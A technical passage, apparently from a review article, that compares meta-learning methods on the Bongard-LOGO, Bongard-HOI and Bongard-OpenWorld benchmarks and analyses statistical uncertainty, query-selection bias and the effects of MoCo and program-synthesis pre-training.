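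The estimate may also be too low, because the abstract test puzzles come in groups of 20 that share a concept, and a learner that cannot represent the concept will tend to do badly on the whole group. If the answers to two queries about the same concept have a correlation of only 0.05, then with 40 queries per concept, the standard error of one score rises from 1.7 to 2.9 points for new attribute pairs and from 1.9 to 3.2 points for the held-out attribute.

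Lafargue and colleagues make a related distinction between new tasks drawn from the same data and tasks drawn from new data. Most published intervals account only for the first kind, so they are often too narrow for judging how a method would do on new data. In Bongard-LOGO, more puzzles about eight straight lines would give a more precise score for that attribute but would not measure performance on the other 24.

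### Free-form puzzles on their own

Nie and colleagues also built a variant with 12,000 puzzles, all free-form. They expected higher scores on it because every puzzle follows the same kind of rule and the stroke style never switches from essential to irrelevant. This makes the variant closer to ordinary few-shot image recognition.

| Method | Training, free-form only | Test, free-form only | Free-form test score in the full benchmark |
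|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL | 74.4 ± 2.5 | 65.2 ± 2.0 | 56.3 |
| ProtoNet | 90.5 ± 0.6 | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 64.6 |
| MetaOptNet | 91.5 ± 0.7 | 66.9 ± 0.5 | 60.3 |
| ANIL | 77.8 ± 0.6 | 63.2 ± 0.7 | 56.6 |
| Meta-Baseline, from scratch | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 70.8 ± 0.2 | 66.3 |
| Meta-Baseline, MoCo | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 72.5 ± 0.5 | 65.9 |
| WReN-Bongard | 96.4 ± 0.8 | 74.5 ± 4.0 | 50.1 |
| CNN-Baseline | 79.9 ± 6.2 | 49.8 ± 1.0 | 51.9 |

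WReN-Bongard rises 24 points, from chance to first place. Its lead over Meta-Baseline with MoCo is smaller than its own variation between runs, so that ranking is uncertain, but a rise this large needs an explanation.

In the full benchmark, WReN-Bongard scored 78.7% in training but barely above chance in testing. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that learning how to learn is crucial for new concepts. In the variant, however, the same network, trained in the same way, generalised better than most of the meta-learners, which undermines that inference. The poor test score is more likely due to combining this architecture with mixed puzzles, or with too few of them. Unlike ProtoNet, WReN-Bongard compares the support examples with one another, which may help with free-form shapes, but the variant doesn't isolate the effect of that feature.

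SNAIL improved by about nine points, more than any other meta-learner. Its training accuracy rose to 74.4%, so it can fit these drawings considerably better than the main results suggest. The claim about optimisation-based methods is also less well supported here. ANIL's accuracy drops 14.6 points from training to test and ProtoNet's drops 22, whereas ANIL had the larger drop in the full benchmark.

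The variant both removes the other puzzle types and more than triples the number of free-form puzzles. An experiment by Song and Yuan (2024), in *Triple-CFN*, helps separate the effects of these changes. They trained a ResNet-18 to give the positive drawings in a puzzle similar embeddings and the negatives dissimilar ones. It scored 88.1% on free-form shapes when trained on all the puzzle types together, and 97.9% when trained only on Bongard-LOGO's free-form puzzles, with none added.

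Mixing the types therefore seems to hurt free-form accuracy. It didn't hurt abstract accuracy, which was slightly lower with separate training (75.0% instead of 76.0% for new attribute pairs, and 72.8% instead of 75.8% for the held-out attribute). One explanation is that 70% of the puzzles in the full benchmark train the backbone to ignore stroke style, which is necessary for solving free-form puzzles.

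### Recognising the shapes

Low scores could also mean that the backbone cannot recognise the drawings. Convolutional networks are usually designed for photographs, and these drawings are thin black lines. To test this, Nie and colleagues trained the same ResNet-15 as an ordinary classifier on two attributes, with 14,000 positive and 14,000 negative drawings for each. It scored 97.0% for "convex" and 97.1% for "has two parts" on new drawings.

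So the architecture can recognise at least these two attributes, even when the shapes vary in size, position and orientation. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation for the low scores. But the classifier was trained on labels for the attribute and had far more examples of it. All the puzzles that involve eight straight lines contain 2,240 positive drawings in total, about a sixth as many as the classifier had. A backbone may be able to learn an attribute from 28,000 labelled drawings and still fail to learn it from puzzles where the attribute isn't labelled.

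The test also covers only 2 of the 25 attributes and no free-form shapes. It therefore doesn't show whether the backbone can distinguish two unfamiliar shapes that differ in one stroke, which is much of the difficulty in free-form puzzles.

Nie and colleagues also shrank the backbone by narrowing its layers, down to a sixteenth of their original width. Training accuracy fell for both methods they tried. ProtoNet's test accuracy also tended to fall, whereas that of Meta-Baseline from scratch stayed roughly level until the smallest size. The choice of backbone can therefore affect how methods rank, even within the metric-based family. Nie and colleagues did not try larger backbones, which would have been more useful for finding out whether capacity limits the scores.

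### Objections from the reviewers

Four reviewers assessed the paper by Nie and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They generally liked the benchmark, though the meta-review of Nie and colleagues' paper notes that some of them found its claims unnecessarily strong. (They seem to have read an earlier version of the results. One reviewer mentions scores of 50% to 60% and a human study with three to five participants. The dataset in the code release by Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Bongard-LOGO-baselines*, has the name "ShapeBongard_V2", which also suggests a revision.)

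One reviewer objected that the difficulty of the test splits was fixed and somewhat arbitrary. Nie and colleagues could have added two or three strokes to the free-form shapes, and could have held out each attribute in turn instead of only one. They answered in the published paper that one extra stroke is a basic test of extrapolation, and that harder tests were unnecessary because the models already struggled with this one.

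That is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but it doesn't address the reliance on a single attribute. All eight methods scored higher on the held-out attribute than on new pairs of familiar attributes, so this split gives no obvious sign that novelty lowers scores. Eight straight lines may be an easy attribute. For example, shapes with that many lines might tend to be more elaborate than the negatives, and a learner could then score above chance without counting anything. Holding out other attributes would show whether the result is typical.

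The same reviewer pointed out that the puzzles require complete invariance to rotation, which ordinary convolutional networks do not have built in. Some networks do, and the reviewer thought they might improve the scores a lot, but Nie and colleagues did not test one. Their attribute classifiers show that an ordinary network can learn to cope with rotation given enough examples, but built-in invariance could still help when examples are scarce. Since every method used the same type of backbone, the omission probably affects the gap between models and people more than the ranking of the families.

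Another reviewer thought the benchmark was in some ways narrower than Bongard's original hundred puzzles, since it has no filled shapes and a limited range of forms. This reviewer also doubted that a model should have to learn all its concepts from these drawings, when people bring much richer visual experience to the task. The human scores therefore measure how hard the puzzles are for people, but they can't be used to compare fairly how efficiently people and models learn.

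The same reviewer advised taking the baseline scores "with a grain of salt", because the creators of a benchmark have little incentive to make existing methods look strong. The reviewer found no particular fault and was impressed by the care taken, but later results suggest the caution was justified. Song and Yuan's ResNet-18, trained on all the puzzle types together, reached 97.9% on new shape pairs and about 76% on each abstract split. A fairly plain convolutional network can therefore do far better than the original table implies, though it's unclear which change mattered, because both the backbone and the loss differ from those of Nie and colleagues.

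The order of the heads is not stable either. Raghuraman and colleagues trained a ResNet-15 with a similar contrastive loss and applied two simple heads to its embeddings. An SVM averaged 69.2% and prototypes 67.1%, reversing the order of MetaOptNet and ProtoNet. The SVM trailed only on free-form shapes, by 3.2 points, and these shapes also accounted for most of MetaOptNet's deficit against ProtoNet. On abstract shapes, however, the SVM scored higher than prototypes once the backbone was trained differently.

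## The same comparison on photographs

Two later benchmarks test several of the same methods on Bongard problems made from photographs. On the first, the three methods that learned anything useful scored about the same. On the second, SNAIL came first, after placing near the bottom before. But that reversal depends on a dozen answers, and the benchmark's method of choosing queries may have favoured SNAIL.

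### Actions and objects

*Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presents puzzles about human-object interactions (HOI). Each concept combines an action with a kind of object, such as riding a bicycle. A puzzle has six positive photographs, six negative ones and a query, each cropped to a single interaction. The photographs come from HAKE, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object and 117 actions.

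The negatives are *hard negatives*, which show the same kind of object as the positives but a different action. If the concept is washing a dog, the negatives might show people walking or feeding dogs. The learner therefore has to recognise what the person is doing, whereas with random negatives it could succeed just by recognising the dog. The same photograph can also be positive in one puzzle and negative in another.

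Actions are hard to label because they overlap. Someone eating a carrot, for example, is usually holding it too. Jiang and colleagues merged actions that look alike, such as scratching and petting a cat, and labelled each photograph with only its most salient action. They also separated holding a banana from being about to eat one. Raghuraman and colleagues still found many wrong labels in the published data. They cleaned the training and validation puzzles by hand but left the test set unchanged so that their scores could be compared with earlier ones.

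Wrong labels also make methods look more alike. If a random 10% of the test queries are mislabelled, every gap in accuracy between methods shrinks by a fifth.

### Scores by type of novelty

The benchmark has about 22,000 training puzzles and four test splits, defined by whether the action and the object appeared in training. The table gives percent accuracy for runs in which the networks received the true positions of the person and the object.

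| Action / object | Concepts | Puzzles | ProtoNet | MetaOptNet | Meta-Baseline | ANIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen / seen | 102 | 4,476 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 52.7 | 87.2 |
| Seen / new | 27 | 4,562 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 58.8 | 50.1 | 90.0 |
| New / seen | 21 | 3,291 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 49.6 | 93.6 |
| New / new | 16 | 1,612 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 94.9 |
| Average of splits | | | 58.3 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 50.2 | 91.4 |

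ProtoNet, MetaOptNet and Meta-Baseline are within 0.3 points of one another on average. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of each average would be about 0.5 points. But the 13,941 test puzzles cover only 166 concepts, and if answers about the same concept had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. Both estimates are larger than the differences between the three methods, so the methods are effectively tied.

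Jiang and colleagues note that most models do worse when actions or objects are new. The drops are small, at most about two points for the three leading methods. But people scored almost eight points higher on the last split than on the first, and the models' training data doesn't affect people's scores. The puzzles with new actions and objects are therefore probably easier, so novelty may lower the models' scores by more than these drops.

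The human scores come from paid online workers with good track records, who could look at a few examples first. Three workers attempted each test puzzle, and Jiang and colleagues discarded the 2.5% of puzzles that all three got wrong. If the 91.4% comes from those same answers, including the discarded puzzles would lower it to about 89% (0.975 × 91.4), a small change compared with the gap of more than 30 points.

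ANIL learned almost nothing, scoring slightly above chance when both the action and the object were familiar and at or below chance otherwise. Fitting a head is probably not the problem in itself, because MetaOptNet also fits one and performed as well as the metric-based methods.

Poor vision may be limiting all three heads, so their tie does not show that they are equally good. Jiang and colleagues also tested a specialised detector of human-object interactions that had trained on every action and object in the benchmark, including those in the test puzzles. They excluded any interaction it detected in the negatives, took the one it detected most often in the positives, and checked whether it also detected that one in the query. This method scored only 62.5%.

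Bongard-HOI has no results for memory-based learners, so it cannot help to place that family.

### Why some runs failed

In practice, a network is not given the true positions of the person and the object, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with boxes from an object detector. Since some test objects are new, they trained the detector to find objects of any kind without naming them. It found the relevant objects but also many others, such as a bench or a wagon.

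Extra boxes matter because of how the backbone builds an embedding. A ResNet-50, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, computes features h_i for each box i. A relation network then combines the boxes in pairs:

$$z=f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(h_i,h_j)\Big)$$

Here g and f are small trained networks. Two boxes, one for a person and one for a bicycle, give four ordered pairs, counting each box with itself, and two of these combine the person and the bicycle. Ten boxes give 100 pairs, of which still only two are relevant. The sum weights every pair equally, so g has to learn to make the other 98 contribute little.

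Meta-Baseline dropped from 58.3% with true boxes to 55.8% with detected ones, and ANIL stayed at chance. ProtoNet gave no meaningful results. MetaOptNet finished training but kept crashing during testing because the problems it passed to its SVM solver violated one of the solver's conditions.

Jiang and colleagues blame noisy boxes, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why Meta-Baseline didn't fail. The sum may tend to grow with the number of boxes, so that embeddings vary more in length. That would affect ProtoNet's squared distances but not Meta-Baseline's cosine similarities. MetaOptNet's solver works with inner products, which can become too large to handle numerically if the embeddings grow. This is speculative, since f could learn to even out the lengths.

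The missing scores are failed runs, not low accuracies. They show that Meta-Baseline was easier to get working with this backbone, but they are little evidence of which head would classify best if they all worked.

### Free-form concepts

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) designed *Bongard-OpenWorld* to use concepts with no fixed structure. It has about 1,010 puzzles, each with its own concept, such as "animals are running" or "a bench near trees". Most concepts come from a large collection of image captions. Annotators wrote the other 27% or so, such as "a plate of high-calorie food", to require common sense or factual knowledge.

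For each concept, ChatGPT wrote ten positive sentences, which add distracting details to the concept, and ten negative ones, which leave out part of it. If the concept is a flying bird, a negative might show a bird building a nest or an aeroplane over mountains. Annotators then searched the web for matching photographs. As in Bongard-LOGO, each puzzle has six positives, six negatives, and one query of each kind.

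The dataset has 610 puzzles for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Wu and colleagues used a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, as the backbone and trained it together with each head. Their best starting weights came from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained to match billions of images with their captions.

| Method | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP with captioning task |
|---|---|---|
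| SNAIL | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| ProtoNet | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| MetaOptNet | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Meta-Baseline | 55.3% | 56.3% |

In the captioning task, the backbone also feeds a pretrained caption generator, which has to produce the concept in words. People scored 91.0%. (They no longer hold the top score. HyperAI's *visual reasoning on bongard openworld*, a leaderboard, lists 93.6% for a system based on the vision-language model Gemini 2.0.)

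Wu and colleagues suggest that SNAIL won because the training set is small and retrieving examples from memory is an inductive bias that lets the learner manage with less data. One would expect the opposite from the algorithms' design, since SNAIL has to learn more from the puzzles than ProtoNet does.

Their results count against the simple form of this explanation. When every method started from random weights, SNAIL scored 49.8%, behind ProtoNet at 54.5% and MetaOptNet at 52.0%. If retrieval made learning from few puzzles easier in general, it should have helped there too. Retrieval is also not unique to SNAIL, since every method here compares the query with the support examples in some way.

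A weaker claim is more plausible, namely that a memory-based learner needs few puzzles once its backbone already extracts good visual features. Raghuraman and colleagues trained a transformer to turn the support set of a Bongard-HOI puzzle into a classifier, using fixed CLIP features. It scored 72.5% after training on their 2,196 cleaned puzzles and 72.1% after training on all 23,041 originals. The cleaner labels may have made up for the smaller number of puzzles, but such a network evidently doesn't need tens of thousands of them.

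That would remove SNAIL's disadvantage without giving it an advantage. Training SNAIL and ProtoNet on Bongard-HOI subsets of different sizes would test directly whether SNAIL's relative performance improves as the subsets shrink. There are at least three other explanations for its lead.

### A lead of twelve answers

SNAIL's lead over ProtoNet with OpenCLIP is 3.0 percentage points, or 245 correct answers against 233 on the 400 queries in the 200 test puzzles. With that many queries, an accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 3.5 points if the methods' mistakes are unrelated.

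As with Bongard-LOGO, the true error may be smaller because both methods were tested on the same queries. Only the queries on which they disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on d queries, the gap has a standard error of roughly √d answers. A lead of twelve answers is at least two standard errors only if d is 36 or less, which is 9% of the queries. For their disagreements to be that few, two methods that are each wrong about 40% of the time would have to make nearly the same mistakes.

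With the captioning task, SNAIL leads ProtoNet by 22 answers, and d could be as high as 121. This lead is harder to dismiss as noise, but the comparison is less fair. According to the published settings, SNAIL could adjust the module that connects the backbone to the caption generator, while ProtoNet and Meta-Baseline had to keep it frozen. The learning rate for the backbone also varied, from 0.00001 for MetaOptNet to 0.0001 for SNAIL. (A high rate is not enough on its own, since Meta-Baseline had the same rate as SNAIL and came last.)

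SNAIL also led with both sets of ImageNet weights that Wu and colleagues tried, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain its lead. But all these runs used the same 200 test puzzles, which could happen to suit SNAIL.

The lead is also no clearer on the more abstract concepts. On the puzzles that need common sense or factual knowledge, ProtoNet scored 59.1% and SNAIL 57.3% with OpenCLIP. With the captioning task, SNAIL was ahead, at 63.6% to ProtoNet's 51.8%. Swings of this size are unsurprising because, with only about 110 queries, each score has a standard error of almost five points.

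### Is it the same SNAIL?

The original SNAIL alternates temporal convolutions with attention layers, and Nie and colleagues describe the version they ran on Bongard-LOGO in the same way. Wu and colleagues describe theirs as having "a transformer architecture". This may only be loose wording, since SNAIL's attention layers are similar to a transformer's, or it may mean that they replaced the convolutions.

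Without convolutions and a causal mask, the network would no longer depend on the arbitrary order of the twelve examples, and it might be easier to train. SNAIL's rise from near last to first could then partly reflect a better model. The new model would still be memory-based, so this affects the comparison between benchmarks more than the result on Bongard-OpenWorld itself.

### Queries far from their own class

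The choice of queries is a more serious problem. Annotators supplied several candidate images for each query. Wu and colleagues embedded them with CLIP and picked the positive candidate furthest from the average of the positives. They chose the negative query in a similar way. They did this to keep the puzzles hard, because otherwise a query often closely resembles a support image.

But a prototype classifier also uses distance to the class average. Suppose the positives in a puzzle average 0 on some scale, the negatives average 2, and the positive candidates lie at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3. The classifier would get the first two right, but the procedure selects the third, which the classifier would get wrong because it is closer to the negatives' average.

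Wu and colleagues measured the effect with an untrained baseline that assigns each query to the side whose images are more similar to it on average. With fixed OpenCLIP features, the baseline scored 10.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored about 15% with two versions of DINO, an encoder not used in the selection, so the effect is not specific to CLIP.

Reversing every answer, so that each query goes to the *less* similar side, would raise the score from 10.5%, which is far below chance, to 89.5%, almost the human score. A learner could therefore do very well on this benchmark by exploiting how its creators chose the queries, without identifying any concepts.

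This could favour SNAIL, because its rule for using the support set is learned and could in principle treat similarity to a class as evidence against belonging to it. Some of the small transformers in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments learned a comparable rule, using the most distant examples to rule out labels. ProtoNet's head always picks the closer prototype, so the backbone has to learn embeddings that put the correct class's prototype closer. MetaOptNet probably has a similar difficulty, since its decision boundary can be close to a prototype classifier's.

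It's unclear how much of this handicap remains after training. Fine-tuning brought ProtoNet to 58.3%, so its backbone overcame most of the initial disadvantage. SNAIL's 61.3% is too low for it to have learned to reverse the similarities reliably, but reversing them occasionally would be enough to give it a three-point lead. Retesting the trained models on randomly chosen queries would show whether that lead depends on how the queries were selected.

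### What survives of the ranking

The table ranks the methods by average test accuracy on all three benchmarks. Methods less than half a point apart share a rank. Meta-Baseline's rank on Bongard-LOGO is for the version without pre-training, and the ranks on Bongard-OpenWorld are for OpenCLIP without the captioning task.

| | Bongard-LOGO | Bongard-HOI | Bongard-OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL (memory-based) | 4= | not tested | 1 |
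| ProtoNet (metric-based) | 2 | 1= | 2= |
| Meta-Baseline (metric-based) | 1 | 1= | 4 |
| MetaOptNet (optimisation-based) | 3 | 1= | 2= |
| ANIL (optimisation-based) | 4= | 4 | not tested |
| Backbone | ResNet-15 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt |
| Starting weights | random | ImageNet | OpenCLIP |
| Training puzzles | 9,300 | about 22,000 | 610 |
| Test queries | 3,600 | 13,941 | 400 |
| Special conditions | mixed puzzle types | true boxes | queries far from own class |

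No ranking of the three families holds across the benchmarks. SNAIL, the memory-based method, is near the bottom on Bongard-LOGO and at the top on Bongard-OpenWorld. Neither result is reliable, because SNAIL barely learned its training puzzles on Bongard-LOGO and its lead on Bongard-OpenWorld is within the noise. Meta-Baseline falls from first to last. The backbone, starting weights, amount of training data and type of puzzle all change between columns, so the table cannot show which of them caused the changes in rank.

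Two narrower patterns were consistent across benchmarks. ANIL did badly on both benchmarks that included it, scoring well below MetaOptNet, so how an optimisation-based learner fits its head seems to matter more than whether it fits one at all. ProtoNet beat MetaOptNet every time, but by at most 1.9 points, and by only 0.3 on each set of photographs.

These gaps between heads are small compared with the effect of the backbone. The three best heads tie at about 58% on Bongard-HOI, but Wu and colleagues report that ProtoNet reaches 71.3% on it with an OpenCLIP backbone.

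## Training from scratch against contrastive pre-training

On photographs, the backbone seemed to matter more than the head. A backbone can start meta-training with random or pre-trained weights, and the papers introducing the three benchmarks all compared the two. Pre-training without labels helped surprisingly little on Bongard problems. Other kinds of pre-training helped more, but how much depended on the method.

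### How MoCo trains a backbone

*Contrastive pre-training* in its usual form needs images but no labels. Nie and colleagues used MoCo (short for "momentum contrast"), which He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced. MoCo takes an image and makes two altered copies, or *views*, for example by cropping it in two different places. One network embeds the first view, the *anchor*, as q. A second network embeds the other view, the *match*, as k₊. Training teaches the first network to pick out the match from among K embeddings of other images, the *negatives*. The loss is

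$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

All the embeddings have length one, so each dot product is a cosine. He et al. set the temperature τ to 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If the match has a cosine of 0.9 with the anchor and a negative has 0.5, the match gets exp(0.4/0.07) ≈ 303 times the negative's weight. One such negative hardly changes the loss, but 303 of them reduce the probability of the match to about a half.

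More negatives make the task harder, but He et al. found that they also lead to better features. Re-embedding them all at every step would take too much memory, since even a machine with eight high-end graphics cards could handle only about 1,000 images at a time. MoCo therefore keeps a *queue* of embeddings from recent batches, adding the newest batch and removing the oldest at each step.

The embeddings in the queue come from slightly different versions of a network, so they are comparable only if that network changes slowly. This is the reason for the second network. Gradients update only the weights θ_q of the first network, and the weights θ_k of the second follow gradually:

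$$\theta_k\leftarrow m\,\theta_k+(1-m)\,\theta_q$$

With m = 0.999, the contribution of the old weights halves in 693 steps, compared with about seven when m = 0.9. The slower setting worked much better, and copying the first network at every step gave poor results. After pre-training, meta-training uses the first network's backbone.

Nie and colleagues used MoCo because Bongard-LOGO has no base classes, which in their view ruled out ordinary supervised pre-training. That is clearly true of the free-form shapes, which are random and nameless, but more debatable for the other puzzles. The software that generates the drawings has access to the category of each shape, one of 627, and Nie and colleagues trained classifiers on two of the attributes. So labels were available, although a learner that trains only on the puzzles would not have them.

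### Every image is its own class

The MoCo loss closely resembles a meta-training loss. *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes the contrastive task as an N-way 1-shot episode, with the anchor as the query and the other embeddings as the support set. Meta-Baseline's cosine head has the same formula when there is one example per class. The head's scale starts at 10, while MoCo's equivalent, 1/τ, is about 14.

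In *The Close Relationship Between Contrastive Learning and Meta-Learning* (2022), Ni, Shu and colleagues conclude that researchers in each field should borrow from the other. In their experiments, meta-learners such as ProtoNet performed about as well as SimCLR, another contrastive method, when trained on episodes of this kind. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via Few-shot Pseudo-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses a queue and a slowly updated second network, like MoCo's, for meta-learning without labels.

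The resemblance extends to optimisation-based learners. Leaving aside the scaling of q to length one, the gradient of the MoCo loss with respect to q is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i}\big(p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=+]\big)\,k_i$$

where the sum includes the match, p_i is the probability assigned to embedding i, and the bracket term is 1 for the match and 0 for the negatives. Training moves against this gradient. It pulls the anchor towards its match and pushes it away from the negatives, hardest from the ones it most resembles.

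The contrastive account of MAML by Kao and colleagues, with a fixed backbone and one inner step from a zero head, leads to almost the same expression. For a query with true label y, and n support examples with embeddings z_i and labels y_i, the gradient with respect to the query's embedding is

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_{y_i}-\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]\big)\,z_i$$

Here η is the inner step size and p_{y_i} is the probability that the adapted head assigns to the class of example i. In first-order MAML, as in MoCo, the backbone receives a gradient through the query but not through the examples the query is compared with.

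Contrastive pre-training is therefore much like meta-training in which every image is its own class. This suits Bongard problems poorly, because two different convex drawings share a concept, but MoCo treats them as negatives and pushes their embeddings apart. It does the same to the positive drawings in a free-form puzzle if one is in the queue when another is the query. It may even push these drawings apart most strongly, because they look so alike.

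### Which features survive

Two views of an image can have the same embedding only if the embedding leaves out whatever differs between them. What the backbone learns therefore depends on how the images are changed. He and colleagues resize and crop each image, alter its colours, and sometimes flip it left to right or turn it grey, but they do not rotate it. Nie and colleagues kept the default settings of the original methods, so their MoCo probably used the same changes.

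In Bongard-LOGO, where size, position and orientation never matter, one would expect these effects:

| Image change | What the embedding learns to ignore | Likely effect on Bongard-LOGO |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and cropping | Size, position and anything outside the crop | Helps with size and position, but may hurt concepts that involve the whole figure, such as symmetry |
| Left-right flip | Handedness | Harmless for most attributes, but may confuse a free-form shape with its mirror image |
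| Colour changes | Colour and brightness | Very little on black line drawings |
| Rotation (not in the standard recipe) | Orientation | Should help with every type of puzzle |

Cropping looks like the biggest problem. One crop may show two sides of a trapezoid while the other shows the remaining two. If the drawing contains two shapes, each crop may show a different one.

Stroke style, by contrast, often remains visible after a crop. In the basic and abstract puzzles, the generator picks one of five styles at random for each stroke, so a four-stroke shape has 5⁴ = 625 possible style combinations. Style is therefore very useful for telling one drawing of a trapezoid from another, which lowers the MoCo loss, but it is irrelevant to the concept in these puzzles.

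These predictions are about drawings, but experiments on photographs support the general idea. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) added random rotation to MoCo, then trained a linear classifier on the features to recognise how an image had been rotated. Its accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 61.1% for ordinary MoCo and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on object categories also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Losing orientation was harmful in these tests but would help on Bongard-LOGO.

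Other photographs show the same trade-off. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the example of flowers, where ignoring colour hurts and ignoring rotation helps, while the reverse is true for most ImageNet categories. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021), stronger colour changes left less colour information in the features and lowered accuracy on flowers and food.

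*Feature Dropout* (2022) questions whether the changes to images are useful because the model learns to ignore them. Colour changes are standard even though recognising bird species requires colour, and converting every image to grey would be a simpler way to make the model ignore colour. This is a good objection to the usual account of why contrastive learning works, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that features lose information. That loss is only partial, since 43.3% is still well above chance.

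Xiao and colleagues also propose a remedy that might suit Bongard problems. They train several embedding spaces on one backbone. One space is invariant to all the image changes, and each of the others remains sensitive to a different change. With this treatment of colour and rotation, the shared features scored 44.0% on a collection of 1,010 species, compared with 36.2% for MoCo. A similar design could keep one space sensitive to stroke style and make another invariant to it, because the drawing programs can easily redraw a shape in a different style.

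### Better training scores, unchanged test scores

Nie and colleagues tried three sets of starting weights for Meta-Baseline on Bongard-LOGO. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting weights | Training | Longer free-form shapes | New shape pairs | New attribute pairs | Held-out attribute | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.4 | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| MoCo | 81.2 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
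| Drawing programs | 85.2 | 68.2 | 75.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 70.7 |

MoCo's benefit in training did not carry over to the test splits, where no score changed by more than 1.1 points. By the rough estimate used earlier for this benchmark, the difference between two test averages has a standard error of a little over one point. MoCo could therefore improve test scores by a point or two, but probably not by as much as it did in training.

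Nie and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting. That is less convincing as a full explanation because pre-training on drawing programs (last row) leaves the same 14.5-point gap between training and test accuracy, yet its test average is four points higher than MoCo's. More likely, MoCo's features make the training puzzles easier to separate but capture little of what new puzzles require. MoCo's pre-training also probably used only the benchmark's own drawings, in which case it added no new visual data.

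MoCo raised test accuracy by 1.7 points in the variant with only free-form puzzles, where stroke style can decide the answer. This is consistent with MoCo preserving style, but the gain is small, and MoCo didn't improve free-form accuracy in the full benchmark.

### Learning to reproduce the drawings

For the last row of the table, Nie and colleagues replaced MoCo with *program synthesis*, in which the network has to recover the commands that drew each image. An LSTM turns the backbone's features into a sequence of vectors, one per stroke. From each vector, a decoder predicts whether the stroke is a line or an arc, its style, and a probability distribution for its length and angle. The distribution can have several peaks, in case more than one value is plausible. The method, called Meta-Baseline-PS, then starts meta-training from the resulting backbone.

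Its lead of 4.0 points over random weights is about 3.4 standard errors, or 2.3 if answers about the same abstract concept have the small correlation assumed earlier. Nie and colleagues see the result as a sign that systems combining neural networks with symbols have potential. However, the meta-learner classifies from image features and never receives a program. The symbols are only labels for pre-training, so the result mainly supports pre-training on content that suits the puzzles.

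To reconstruct a drawing, the backbone has to encode every stroke and the angles between strokes, which MoCo's crops can hide. The largest gain, 7.6 points, was on the held-out attribute, eight straight lines, which can be read almost directly from a program. The gain may therefore be weak evidence about attributes that are harder to read from a program, such as symmetry.

Program synthesis also has an unfair advantage over MoCo because it uses detailed labels. The comparison shows that better starting weights can help this backbone and head, but not whether a method without labels could produce them. MoCo with added rotation and gentler crops would be an easy first test.

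### The same test on photographs of actions

Jiang and colleagues compared two backbones on Bongard-HOI, both pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. One was trained with object labels and the other without labels, using MoCo v2. The table gives Meta-Baseline's accuracy in percent with each backbone when it used bounding boxes from an object detector.

| Action / object | Random weights | MoCo v2 | ImageNet labels |
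|---|---|---|---|
| Seen / seen | 54.6 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| Seen / new | 53.8 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| New / seen | 54.6 | 54.3 | 55.6 |
| New / new | 53.9 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| Average | 54.2 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

Jiang and colleagues call pre-training, including MoCo, "very helpful", but MoCo improved the average by less than 0.1 points. Scores rose slightly when the action was familiar and fell slightly when it was new. This resembles the result on Bongard-LOGO, where MoCo helped only with the training puzzles, but the changes here are small enough to be noise.

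The labels added 1.6 points, which is a little over two standard errors if all the answers are independent, and slightly less than one with the correlation assumed earlier for puzzles that share a concept. The labels also teach a backbone to recognise objects, but the positives and negatives in these puzzles show the same kind of object and differ in the action.

The setup may have hidden some of the benefit of pre-training. The detector supplied many irrelevant boxes, which kept every version of Meta-Baseline close to chance. The detector had also been trained on labelled photographs, so even the run that started from random weights was not entirely from scratch.

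### Does pre-training help some families more?

Wu and colleagues compared starting weights for all three families on Bongard-OpenWorld.

| Starting weights | SNAIL | MetaOptNet | ProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.8% | 52.0% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet-1K labels | 58.5% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-22K labels | 60.5% | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 61.3% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Gain from random to OpenCLIP | 11.5 points | 6.0 points | 3.8 points |

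OpenCLIP is also trained contrastively, but the training pairs each photograph with its caption rather than with another view of the same photograph. It therefore learns features that help predict what people write about images. This suits Bongard-OpenWorld, where most concepts come from captions.

SNAIL started at chance and gained the most. This fits the earlier suggestion that a memory-based learner can learn from few puzzles once it has a good backbone. Most of SNAIL's gain came from the smaller set of ImageNet labels, which suggests that it mainly needed basic visual features.

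SNAIL gained 7.7 points more than ProtoNet, but this difference between families is uncertain because it combines four scores, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. It may be smaller because all four scores use the same test queries.

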